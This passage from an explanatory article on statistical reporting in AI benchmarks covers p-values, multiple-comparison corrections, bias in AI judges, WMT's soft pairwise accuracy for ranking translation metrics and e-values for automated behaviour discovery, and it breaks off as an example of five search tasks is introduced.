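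For a single pair, the ratio adds no information to the p-value, as the paper acknowledges, because it equals (z/2.80)², where z is the gap in standard errors. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a p-value of 0.005, so calling a pair "resolved" is the same as applying the stricter threshold that Daniel Benjamin and co-authors proposed. The label discards information, as "significant" does. The ratio itself is graded, and "half as many questions as needed" may be easier to understand than a p-value.

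The number of questions needed is also very uncertain, because it depends on the square of a noisy gap. The 95 percent interval for the HellaSwag gap runs from 0.003 to 0.913 points. Detecting a gap at the upper end would take about 5,100 questions, while detecting one at the lower end would take hundreds of millions. The smallest gap that the benchmark can detect with 80 percent power is more stable, because it depends on how often the models disagree but hardly at all on which one scored higher. It is 2.80 standard errors, or 0.65 points for this pair.

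The HellaSwag gap is one of 40 comparisons in the paper, which come from five small open models on four tests. Eleven are unresolved:

| Observed gap | Pairs | Unresolved | Unresolved after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The closest pair is on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning with 1,267 questions. Mistral-7B-Instruct alone answered 121 of them correctly, and Llama-3-8B alone answered 120. Resolving a gap that small would take about 2.4 million questions. The count of 11 depends on the estimated correlation between the models' answers. In the paper, changing that estimate by 0.10 in either direction produced counts from 9 to 12, and the HellaSwag pair became resolved at the higher correlation.

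### What to print for each comparison

A reader can judge a comparison without a verdict if the report gives five numbers and names the test:

| Item | HellaSwag gap |
|---|---|
| Difference | gemma-7B ahead by 0.46 points |
| 95 percent interval | 0.00 to 0.91 points |
| p-value | 0.049 (McNemar's test, chi-square approximation) |
| BH-adjusted p-value | about 0.06 |
| Family size | 40 comparisons |

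The report needs both p-values because the unadjusted one describes the evidence about this pair, while the adjusted one depends on the other tests and shows whether the pair would belong to a list of discoveries. If the family contained only the ten HellaSwag comparisons, the gap between gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B would have the largest p-value, with a BH-adjusted value of 0.049, and the other nine p-values would all be below 0.005. Adding the 30 comparisons from other tests changes none of the HellaSwag answers, but it raises the pair's adjusted value to about 0.06, so the pair would no longer be a discovery at a target level of 0.05. Under Holm's rule, the same addition would raise the adjusted value from 0.049 to between 0.39 and 0.54.

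Converting an adjusted p-value into bits or a Bayes factor would therefore be a mistake. Adjusted values can also hide differences in evidence, as with the three pairs on Chandrahas's leaderboard that shared an adjusted value of 0.065. Reporting the family size helps readers see what the correction covered, but they need all the unadjusted p-values to redo it for another family. Reporting every model's score on every question, which is also on the paper's checklist, would let outsiders run the paired tests themselves.

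The interval can show whether the gap is large enough to matter, which neither p-value can. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues treat differences of less than one point as negligible in their example. By that standard, the HellaSwag models are practically equal. The 90 percent interval for the gap, from 0.08 to 0.84 points, lies entirely within one point of zero, so the result passes an equivalence test at 0.05. The same gap can therefore be statistically significant and too small to matter. The analyst has to choose the margin beforehand, because the result would have failed the test with a margin of half a point.

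A report should also specify what kind of noise its interval covers. The HellaSwag interval treats the questions as a draw from a larger pool. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, some leading evaluations only rerun a model on the same questions and measure how much its score varies. An interval based on these reruns covers the randomness in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions. Suppose one model gets 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 50, and both give the same answers every time. Rerunning the test would show no noise, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

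Rerunning still reduces noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by about 8 points for a paired test to give a p-value of 0.05. Averaging many answers to each question lowers that difference to between 2 and 4 points.

### Intervals for selected results

Ordinary 95 percent intervals are suitable when a report prints every comparison, because on average 5 percent of the printed intervals miss the true difference. If the report shows only the comparisons that look interesting, more than 5 percent may miss. For example, if every null hypothesis is true and the report prints only results with p-values below 0.05, every printed interval excludes the true difference, which is zero.

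The 2005 method of Benjamini and Yekutieli adjusts for this selection by giving each of the R discoveries among m tests an interval with a confidence level of 1 − R × q/m, where q is the target level. In the heart-attack trial, BH selected 4 of 15 outcomes at a target level of 0.05, so the confidence level is 1 − 4 × 0.05/15, or 98.7 percent. Each interval extends 2.47 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, which makes it about 26 percent wider.

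The method limits the expected share of printed intervals that miss the true value, counted as zero when none are printed. An interval at this level misses with probability R × q/m, and each miss adds 1/R to the share. As in the proof for BH, R cancels, so each of the m comparisons adds at most q/m to the expected share. The total is at most q if the tests are independent. The intervals also agree with BH's decisions, because each one excludes zero exactly when its p-value is at or below R × q/m.

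This protection applies only to a list that BH selected. A reader who scans a full table and remembers the most striking row is also selecting, and a formula based on R cannot account for that. Simultaneous intervals account for any choice of row because they are wide enough that, 95 percent of the time, all of them contain their true differences. With 40 comparisons, the simultaneous interval for the HellaSwag gap runs from about −0.3 to 1.2 points.

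### Two sets of recommendations from 2026

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends both graded evidence and a strict threshold. Its 33 guidelines cover trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure the effect on their performance. The first guideline is to treat p-values as continuous evidence and report them exactly, with effect sizes and intervals. It replaces "significant" and "non-significant" with "suggestive", "strong" and "very strong". But it also recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the causal effects of AI.

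The standard is stricter because the field is young, so a false positive could set a bad precedent for later studies and for decisions about deployment. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. The stricter threshold requires a larger sample. A trial with 80 percent power to detect an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, in the middle of the range that the guidelines suggest for planning, needs about 217 people per group at a threshold of 0.005, compared with 128 at 0.05.

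The three labels still require thresholds, because someone must decide where "suggestive" ends. The guidelines give no boundaries. In the proposal by Daniel Benjamin and co-authors, "suggestive" covers p-values from 0.005 to 0.05, so the HellaSwag gap would be suggestive at 0.049 and have no label at 0.054. Printing the p-value alongside the label reduces this problem, because readers can see how close the two values are.

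These guidelines don't apply directly to benchmarks, where an extra question usually costs far less than an extra participant, but their advice on effect sizes carries over easily. Researchers should report the effect in its original units, decide in advance how large an effect would matter in practice, and discuss practical importance separately from statistical significance.

In 2026, Arawjo released evalstats, a software package for benchmarks and other AI evaluations. It puts estimates and intervals first and lets users turn p-values off. Its charts show each interval as a band that fades through four confidence levels, from 68 to 99 percent. They leave out the dot that usually marks the average, because a dot encourages readers to see a yes-or-no result. The package does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items.

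Even so, evalstats uses a significance level of 0.05 to group models that it cannot separate and to produce a plain-language summary, such as that two models are tied for best. A user who turns off the p-values and reads only the summary still gets a binary verdict.

Arawjo also shows that putting intervals first helps only if the intervals are accurate. In one demonstration, Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages with a small model, repeatedly drawing 20 messages from a set of 120 whose results were known. A developer who chose the prompt with the highest score would have picked an inferior one 43 percent of the time. For the 28 pairs of prompts, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true difference in only 88 percent of cases. Even after a correction for 28 comparisons, at least one bootstrap interval failed to contain the true difference in about 90 percent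 of draws.

With the default method in evalstats, at least one interval missed its true value in 0.6 percent of draws, well below the intended 5 percent, so the intervals were wider than necessary. They ruled out the worst prompt in 97 percent of draws with 80 messages but in 3 percent with 20, so 20 messages were too few to compare eight prompts.

### When an AI judge is biased

Graded evidence can be badly wrong if the scores are biased. Many evaluations use a language model to grade answers, and researchers often check that it agrees well with human graders before running tests on its scores. Arawjo gives an example using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six language models graded every essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores. A test for any difference between the topics gave a p-value of 0.00019, and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after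 Holm's correction. With scores from trained human graders on the same essays, the p-value was 0.47.

The AI scores give 12.4 bits of surprise and a maximum Bayes factor of about 226, while the human scores give 1.1 bits. The AI judges had rated one topic too high and another slightly too low, and the test correctly detected that their scores differed. BH and Holm cannot correct the judges' errors, because both require each p-value to be valid for the question the researcher cares about. With more essays, the mistaken result would look even more convincing.

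High agreement with human graders does not remove the risk. In this example, agreement measured by weighted kappa was 0.66, which researchers conventionally describe as substantial. In Arawjo's simulations with scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias is many standard errors from zero. For right-or-wrong scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but one judge with an agreement of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37 percent of the time.

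The remedy in evalstats is prediction-powered inference, which combines the AI scores with a smaller random sample of human scores. In its simplest form, the corrected average for one topic is

average AI score on all essays + average of (human score − AI score) on the sample

The second term estimates the judge's bias and removes it. The standard error includes the uncertainty in that estimate, so researchers cannot just subtract the bias and treat the adjusted AI scores as human ones. With 30 human scores per topic, the corrected p-value was 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of which essays had human scores, the corrected p-value was below 0.05 in 5.0 percent of them.

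The AI scores still helped. If ρ is the correlation between the AI and human scores, N the number of essays per topic and n the number with human scores, the corrected analysis is about as precise as one with

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

human scores alone. Here ρ² was 0.42, so 30 human scores were worth about 47. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores per group and a ρ² of at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, the AI judge is hardly worth using.

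A leaderboard with an AI judge, such as APEX-Accounting, faces the same risk if the judge favors one model's style. A bias that raises every model's score equally would not change the differences between models.

### Earlier criticism in machine learning

Machine learning researchers criticized significance tests long before the recent guidelines. *Position* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chris Drummond warned in 2006 that researchers in the field were misusing the tests. That same year, Demšar recommended the tests that many of them later used. By 2017 Demšar had joined Alessio Benavoli and colleagues in arguing for Bayesian analysis instead.

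Sadeqi Azer and colleagues brought the argument to language processing. They objected that p-values encourage researchers to declare one system better without considering by how much. Of the 55 researchers in the field they surveyed, 86 percent were at least fairly confident that they could interpret a p-value, but only a small share answered a basic question about it correctly. The word "significant" also caused confusion. When an abstract claimed that one system "significantly improves" on another, 82 percent expected a hypothesis test and 57 percent expected a notable improvement.

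The survey went to about 450 people and had a low response rate, so those who answered may not be typical. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues advise researchers to decide what they want to claim and then choose a method that can support that kind of claim, and they do not recommend a single replacement. For example, a claim that one system is better by a useful margin needs an interval as well as a p-value.

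Herrmann and colleagues make the more fundamental criticism that significance tests were designed for random samples from a defined population, but nobody has defined the population of data sets that a collection of benchmarks represents. Researchers who propose a new method also tend to choose the data sets and to tune their own method more carefully than competing methods. Herrmann and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method could reach almost any rank, depending on the data sets, the metric and how the researchers combined the results, so adding a significance test to such a comparison tells readers little.

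This criticism applies to intervals and Bayes factors as much as to p-values. The HellaSwag interval shows how the gap might change with other questions of the same kind, but it doesn't show whether gemma-7B would also lead on a different test of common sense. Herrmann and colleagues accept testing but ask for fewer routine tests and more neutral comparisons, in which researchers with no method of their own to promote fix the design and calculate the sample size in advance.

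### If most papers report no statistics

Many benchmark papers report no statistics, so the debate about thresholds can seem remote from benchmark research. Arawjo cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16 percent reported any statistics. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues checked 439 papers from a leading language-processing conference in 2018 and found p-values in 73, confidence intervals in 6 and Bayesian methods in none.

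Other researchers often cannot supply the missing information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.

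One could therefore object that machine learning needs thresholds more than medicine does. A rule that a claim must have a p-value below 0.05 is easy to state and check. Without it, researchers who now report nothing might present any lead as "graded evidence", and reviewers would have no clear reason to reject the claim. Ioannidis raised a similar concern about medicine.

The objection is a good reason to require statistics, but a weaker reason to require a verdict. A threshold has no effect on a paper that contains no test, and reviewers can check for a difference, an interval and a p-value just as easily as for an asterisk marking significance. Reporting these numbers also discourages overstated claims. Given only a verdict from the approximate test, someone could write that gemma-7B significantly outperforms Llama-3-8B, but that sentence would look exaggerated next to an interval from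 0.00 to 0.91 points. Herrmann and colleagues warn conference organizers against simply asking whether a paper used statistical tests, because that encourages the routine testing they criticize.

Reviewers would still need rules, and graded reporting makes some of them more important. If researchers can choose the family, the test or the smallest gap that matters after seeing the results, they can make a weak result look stronger without mentioning a threshold. A reviewer can ask for evidence that they made these choices beforehand.

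Arawjo supports both intervals and p-values because the lack of any measure of uncertainty is a much greater problem than the choice between them. It is unclear how much decisions would change with better reporting. Arawjo did not test evalstats with users, and asks whether people would ignore uncertainty even when the statistics are sound.

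## Ranking machine translation metrics: p-values used as degrees of confidence

WMT, an annual conference where researchers compare machine translation systems, also ranks automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. Since 2024, its official ranking of metrics has used p-values as a continuous measure of confidence. Developers usually rely on metrics because human evaluation is slow and expensive. BLEU, for example, counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human one, and COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings. For the ranking, people evaluate the output of a dozen or more systems, and a metric does well if it compares those systems as the people do.

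The organizers have changed their measure of agreement several times. From 2014 they used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. But a single very good or very bad system can dominate this correlation, and in 2021 they replaced it with pairwise accuracy.

### Pairwise accuracy and near-ties

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, argued that people mostly use a metric to decide which of two systems is better. They therefore measured how often a metric makes the same choice as human raters:

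pairwise accuracy = pairs of systems ranked the same way by metric and humans / all pairs

On 3,344 pairs of systems, COMET had an accuracy of 83.4 percent and BLEU 74.6 percent.

This measure gives a near-tie the same weight as a clear win. For 1,627 of the pairs, the human ratings showed no significant difference. The published figures imply that COMET agreed with the human ranking on about 70 percent of these pairs and BLEU on about 60 percent. On the other 1,717 pairs, COMET agreed on 96.5 percent and BLEU on 88.2 percent. For almost half of the pairs in each metric's overall score, the human ranking may therefore be due to chance.

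Kocmi and colleagues recognized the problem and also reported accuracy without the doubtful pairs. But excluding them brings back a significance threshold, and the resulting accuracy still doesn't reflect how clearly the metric scores one system above the other.

### Partial credit for matching confidence

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which keeps every pair and gives partial credit. For systems i and j, they calculate one p-value from the human scores, pʰ, and another from the metric's scores, pᵐ. Both are one-sided, so they show direction as well as strength. A value near 0 favors system i, a value near 1 favors system j, and 0.5 means a tie. Then

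SPA = average over all pairs of 1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|

Pairwise accuracy is the same formula with each p-value first rounded to 0 or 1. Four examples show what the rounding discards:

| Human p-value | Metric p-value | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.04 |

In the first row, the human and metric scores both show the systems to be nearly equal, but pairwise accuracy gives no credit because the small differences point in opposite directions. In the second, humans clearly prefer one system and the metric scores are almost tied. Pairwise accuracy gives full credit, even though the metric's ranking could easily have gone the other way. The third row reverses the roles, and SPA penalizes the overconfident metric by the same amount as in the second. When confidence is high for both humans and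 metric, as in the last row, pairwise accuracy and SPA nearly agree.

The rounding also adds noise. Suppose two systems are equally good and the errors in the human and metric scores are unrelated. Pairwise accuracy then gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Under SPA, both p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the credit averages 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.24, about half that of pairwise accuracy.

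P-values also put every metric on the same scale, however it scores translations. They range from 0 to 1, which limits the influence of an unusually bad system.

### P-values from shuffled scores

Thompson and colleagues calculate the p-values with a paired permutation test. If two systems are equally good, it shouldn't matter which of them produced which translation. The test uses this idea as follows:

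1. Calculate the difference between the systems' average scores.
2. For each segment of text, usually a sentence or a paragraph, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two systems' scores.
3. Recalculate the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times.

The p-value is the share of shuffles in which system i's lead is at least as large as its real lead. If i leads by 10 points and 1 percent of shuffles produce a lead that large, the p-value is 0.01. If i trails by 10 points, about 99 percent of shuffles give i a better result, and the p-value is 0.99. The analyst calculates the p-value once from the human scores and once from the metric's scores.

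The test doesn't assume that scores follow a normal distribution, which is useful because the shape of the distribution varies widely between metrics. With a thousand shuffles, a p-value near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.016, so SPA can vary slightly between runs. Thompson and colleagues reuse the same shuffles for every pair of systems to save time. This makes the p-values depend on each other, but the researchers argue that this should not matter, because they use the p-values only as approximate degrees of confidence and don't claim that any system is significantly better.

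For the same reason, the p-values inside SPA need no correction for multiple comparisons. Nobody reports a list of discoveries from them. Adjusting them with BH would do harm, because the credit a metric gets for one pair of systems would then depend on which other systems were included.

### When a metric is more certain than the human raters

A metric's SPA is higher the closer its p-value is to the human p-value, which depends on how noisy the human scores are. Suppose the human scores put one system ahead by one standard error, for a one-sided p-value of 0.16. If a metric's scores show the same lead with half the noise, its p-value is 0.023. The metric ranks the two systems correctly on better evidence, but its SPA for this pair is only 0.86.

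Human scores can be very noisy. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, asked ten professional annotators to score 651 translations from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. When the team ran its own AI-based metric ten times, the figure was 3.3. A consistent metric can still make the same mistake every time. But as metrics become more precise than the human scores they are judged against, SPA could penalize some of the best ones. Collecting more human scores would reduce the penalty. As both p-values approached 0 or 1, SPA would approach pairwise accuracy.

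### Stability and tied metrics

Thompson and colleagues tested SPA's stability. They could not check directly whether it ranks the metrics better, because nobody knows the true ranking. They used expert annotations from WMT in 2022 and 2023, covering six combinations of year and language pair, each with 12 to 15 translation systems and 20 to 25 metrics.

The first test removed systems at random and compared the new ranking of metrics with the ranking based on all systems. Averaged over 1,000 trials, SPA's ranking changed less than pairwise accuracy's in all six cases. The second test reduced the number of segments and calculated bootstrap intervals for two strong metrics, xCOMET and MetricX-23. The intervals for SPA were narrower and reached their final width with fewer segments.

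Stability alone is weak evidence for SPA, because ranking metrics alphabetically would also be perfectly stable. A better argument is that pairwise accuracy often gives several metrics the same score. For English to German in 2022, there were 14 systems and so 91 pairs. The best metric agreed with the humans on 74 pairs and the worst on 57, so only 18 scores were possible for 21 metrics. The metrics had 11 distinct scores, and five metrics tied on one score. SPA gave all 21 metrics different scores.

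### A threshold for measuring the gain

Thompson and colleagues also tested whether the differences between metrics were significant. For two metrics, a second permutation test swaps their scores at random and recalculates the difference in SPA or pairwise accuracy. The table counts the p-values at or below 0.05. Its last two columns give the BH limit at that rank for a target level of 0.05:

| Languages and year | Pairs of metrics | Significant, pairwise accuracy | Significant, SPA | BH limit, pairwise accuracy | BH limit, SPA |
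|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2022 | 210 | 108 | 163 | 0.026 | 0.039 |
| Chinese–English 2022 | 210 | 150 | 177 | 0.036 | 0.042 |
| English–Russian 2022 | 190 | 88 | 133 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| English–German 2023 | 276 | 171 | 206 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Hebrew–English 2023 | 300 | 180 | 224 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Chinese–English 2023 | 300 | 186 | 229 | 0.031 | 0.038 |

On average across the six rows, SPA produced 31 percent more significant comparisons and 40 percent more significance clusters, which are groups of metrics that share a rank.

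Counting results below 0.05 is an awkward way to defend a measure that avoids thresholds. The count could also be high for a measure that precisely captured some irrelevant feature of the metrics. The gain is credible because both measures give the metrics similar scores, which suggests that SPA measures nearly the same thing with less noise. The narrower intervals support the same conclusion without a threshold, though Thompson and colleagues calculated them for only two metrics.

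### Correcting the comparisons between metrics

Thompson and colleagues do report which differences are significant here, but they describe no correction for multiple comparisons. With BH, all 163 results in the first row would remain significant only if their largest p-value was at most 0.039. For the 108 pairwise accuracy results, the limit would be 0.026. The published counts do not show how many p-values lie between these limits and 0.05.

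They do allow the 1995 paper's cautious estimate of the false share. At a cut-off of 0.05, the estimate is 6 to 7 percent for SPA and 7 to 11 percent for pairwise accuracy, depending on the row. Both ranges are fairly close to a target of 5 percent, so BH would probably remove few results. BH is also stricter on the list with fewer discoveries, so it might well increase SPA's advantage. Multiple comparisons are therefore not a strong reason to doubt the 31 percent.

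A family-wise correction would be harder to apply to WMT's own rankings. In 2024 the conference ranked 26 metrics, which make 325 pairs. Bonferroni's limit would be 0.00015, but the organizers used at most 1,000 shuffles, which is too few to estimate such a small p-value. They also checked the estimated p-value after every hundred shuffles and stopped if it was below 0.02 or above 0.50. This saves computation when a p-value only needs to be compared with 0.05, but it makes the estimates imprecise. If the true p-value is 0.04, the estimate has about a 9 percent chance of being below 0.02 after the first hundred shuffles.

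### Significance clusters

To turn the comparisons into ranks, WMT gives rank 1 to the highest-scoring metric and to each one below it until a metric differs significantly from any already considered. That metric starts rank 2, and the process continues down the list.

The rule can put metrics in different clusters even when they do not differ significantly. Suppose metric A beats C with a p-value of 0.03, while the p-values are 0.20 for A against B and 0.40 for B against C. A and B share rank 1 and C gets rank 2, although there is very little evidence that B is better than C. Thompson and colleagues saw this happen several times with pairwise accuracy, and they and the WMT organizers both warn about it. The 40 percent increase in clusters is therefore weaker evidence than the increase in significant comparisons, because metrics on opposite sides of a cluster boundary may not differ significantly.

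The top of the 2024 ranking shows how little a boundary may mean:

| Metric | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMetrics-MT | 0.725 | 1 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | 0.721 | 1 |
| XCOMET | 0.719 | 1 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE | 0.714 | 2 |
| gemba_esa | 0.711 | 2 |

Scores within rank 1 span 0.006, but only 0.005 separates the last metric in rank 1 from the first in rank 2. Multiple comparisons also matter more here than in the overall count. The fourth metric could join the winners only if it did not differ significantly from any of the three above it, so a single p-value below 0.05 was enough to exclude it. Rank intervals, like those for APEX-Accounting, would avoid these misleading boundaries. In the example with A, B and C, the intervals would be 1 to 2 for A, 1 to 3 for B and 2 to 3 for C.

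### WMT's use of SPA from 2024 to 2026

Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, made SPA the official measure for comparing whole systems. They chose it because pairwise accuracy rewards or penalizes metrics almost at random when two systems are nearly tied. Their average scores, shown in the table above, give equal weight in each of three language pairs to SPA and to a measure of how well metrics rank translations of the same segment.

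*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) kept SPA and compared it with pairwise accuracy on 45 metrics and 14 language pairs. The two scores differed by 0.01 or less for 39 of the metrics. SPA produced 20 clusters, while pairwise accuracy produced 10. This supports the earlier finding on new data, though the same reservations about counting clusters apply.

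They made the comparison because simple metrics that compare a translation's wording with a human reference had done surprisingly well. These metrics did better than in recent years and even beat some that researchers had trained on human ratings. The choice of SPA did not explain this, because pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same ranking.

For 2026, WMT (2026) announced that it would again evaluate metrics on both segments and whole systems, but left the details for later. According to the Tencent team, the published results use SPA for systems and, for segments, a Pearson correlation based on differences between translations, although WMT had dropped Pearson correlation in 2024. The team reports that its own metric has the highest average on these two measures, 0.832 against 0.830 for the best official entry, but gives no interval or p-value for that lead. IWSLT's *Speech Translation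 Metrics track* also adopted SPA for 2026.

### Criticism of SPA and of its human standard

The permutation test averages scores over segments, but BLEU's score for a whole test set is not the average of its segment scores. The organizers themselves, Lavie and colleagues, call the averaging "technically incorrect" for BLEU and several other metrics. The effect seems small. In 2025, BLEU scored 0.770 under SPA and 0.767 under pairwise accuracy, which needs no averaging.

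A more serious problem is that a metric's scores can match human judgments for the wrong reasons. WMT includes "sentinel" metrics, which lack information needed to judge a translation properly. One takes only the translation as input, so it cannot check whether the meaning is right. For English to Spanish in 2024, it had an SPA of 0.785 and shared a rank with XCOMET, which had 0.791. A likely explanation is that systems that preserve the meaning also tend to produce fluent text. For Japanese to Chinese, fluency was a much poorer guide to quality, and the sentinel scored only 0.610 against XCOMET's 0.890.

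Pairwise accuracy has the same weakness. In 2025, a sentinel of this kind averaged 0.572 under SPA and 0.573 under pairwise accuracy. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) uses both measures to study the trade-off between adequacy (how well a translation preserves the original meaning) and fluency. Its follow-up, *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), treats the balance as a parameter the evaluator can set.

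*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) bases another proposal on a different use of metrics, which is to reduce the amount of human annotation needed. It applies the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo used on the student essays. The amount of annotation saved depends on the correlation between automatic and human scores for individual items. SPA does not measure that correlation, so the metric that best ranks whole systems may not save the most annotation.

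## An automated search for model behaviours: when a yes-or-no list is needed

WMT can treat p-values as degrees of confidence because nobody has to turn the p-values within its ranking into a list of findings. An automated search for a model's behaviours has to produce such a list. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, by Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), studies searches in which one AI model, the discovery agent, investigates another, the target. The agent proposes a hypothesis, such as that an image generator draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat. It tests the hypothesis with prompts, then reports the patterns it classifies as real. The paper's own search method is called DISCO.

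A cut-off is hard to avoid in an automated search. An agent could propose hypotheses forever but has a limited number of queries, so it must keep deciding which hypotheses to pursue. A developer who reads the results must then decide which supposed failures to fix. The argument for dropping cut-offs still applies to the description of each finding, which can include an effect size and the strength of the evidence, but the search still needs a way to select which findings to report.

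Madras and colleagues first tried five search methods that rely on raw percentages or the agent's judgment instead of a statistical test. They put the false discovery rates (FDRs) of these methods at 0.4 to 0.95. The crudest method asks the target to describe its own behavior. One such search concluded that gpt-image-2, asked to complete half-drawn symmetrical pictures, succeeded less than 90 percent of the time on mazes, snowflakes and other intricate patterns. In a follow-up check, the model succeeded 99 times out of 100.

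### From p-values to e-values

An agent's hypotheses may overlap, and the result of one test influences what the agent tests next. BH isn't guaranteed to control the false discovery rate under every such dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) is, but only if each p-value is valid by itself, which it won't be if the agent keeps collecting data until the result looks good.

Madras and colleagues therefore use e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 when that hypothesis is true. Glenn Shafer, in ERCIM News' collection of short articles *E-values* (2026), explains it as the result of an imaginary bet. You stake one dollar against the null hypothesis, at odds that give you no expected profit if it is true. An e-value of 50 means you now have 50 dollars. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of this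 is at most 1 in 50, because otherwise the expected value would be above 1.

An analyst can convert a p-value into an e-value with the formula

E = κ × p^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and 0.0001 becomes 50. Vovk and Wang's *E-values* (2019) explains why this works. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the area under the curve over that range is exactly 1, so the expected value of E is 1.

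The maximum Bayes factor for the HellaSwag gap used the same formula, with κ (written ξ there) chosen to maximise the result for the observed p-value. For a p-value of 0.0001, this would give 399 instead of 50, but the result would not be an e-value, because its expected value under a true null hypothesis is infinite. Averaging the formula over every κ from 0 to 1 does produce an e-value, which is 118 for this p-value.

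Converting a p-value to an e-value discards evidence. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) uses a similar formula in an example where a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 9. Without further assumptions, the only way to turn an e-value back into a p-value is to take its reciprocal, which here is 0.11.

### The e-BH rule and its proof

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted BH to e-values. For m hypotheses and a target level q, their e-BH procedure is:

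1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest rank i at which the e-value is at least m/(i × q).
3. Reject the i hypotheses with the largest e-values. If no rank qualifies, reject nothing.

The proof that e-BH controls the FDR is much shorter than the one for BH. Suppose the procedure makes R discoveries. Every rejected hypothesis then has an e-value of at least m/(R × q), which rearranges to

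1/R ≤ q × Eᵢ/m

A true null hypothesis adds 1/R to the false share if e-BH rejects it and nothing if it does not. Since e-values are never negative, the contribution is at most q × Eᵢ/m either way. The expected value of Eᵢ is at most 1, so each of the m₀ true null hypotheses adds at most q/m on average, and

FDR ≤ q × m₀/m

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, no matter how the terms depend on each other, so this proof needs no assumption about dependence, unlike the BH proof.

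The argument also covers any other list of R hypotheses whose e-values are all at least m/(R × q), as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) points out. With e-values, unlike p-values, a developer can therefore delete duplicate or uninteresting findings from the e-BH list, as long as the rest still meet the minimum for the shorter list.

### Ten hypotheses at a target level of 0.10

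Suppose an agent tests ten hypotheses with q at 0.10 and κ at 0.5. Two p-values are 0.0001 and the other eight are large. At rank 2, e-BH requires an e-value of 10/(2 × 0.10), or 50. Both small p-values convert to exactly 50, so e-BH rejects both hypotheses. If one of those two p-values were 0.00011 instead, its e-value would be 47.7 and e-BH would reject neither, because a single discovery needs an e-value of 100.

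BH would reject both hypotheses with p-values as high as 0.02, which is 200 times as large. The table gives the highest p-value that each procedure accepts at four of the ranks:

| Rank | e-value needed | e-BH | Boosted e-BH | BY | BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.000025 | 0.0006 | 0.0034 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.0023 | 0.0068 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.0006 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.10 |

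Boosting, which Wang and Ramdas also proposed, recovers some of the lost power. With ten hypotheses, e-BH only checks whether an e-value has passed one of ten limits, from 10 to 100. An e-value of 70 has the same effect as one of 50, so the analyst can round every e-value down to the nearest limit, or to zero, without changing the decisions. Rounding lowers the expected value under a true null hypothesis, so the analyst can first multiply the e-values by a constant, about 4.8 in this example, that brings the expected value after rounding back to 1. To calculate the constant, the analyst must know how the p-values of true null hypotheses are distributed.

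For a single round of tests, BY is a better choice than converting p-values to e-values, because it also allows any dependence and is more lenient than boosted e-BH at the first five ranks. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) notes that BH and BY are both special cases of e-BH, so the strictness in the third column comes from the conversion formula and not from e-BH itself. E-values are more useful when evidence arrives in several rounds. If each round uses fresh data, the analyst can multiply the e-values together, and the product is still an e-value even if earlier results determined whether another round was run.

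### Five search tasks with and without e-BH

Madras and colleagues set the agents five tasks:

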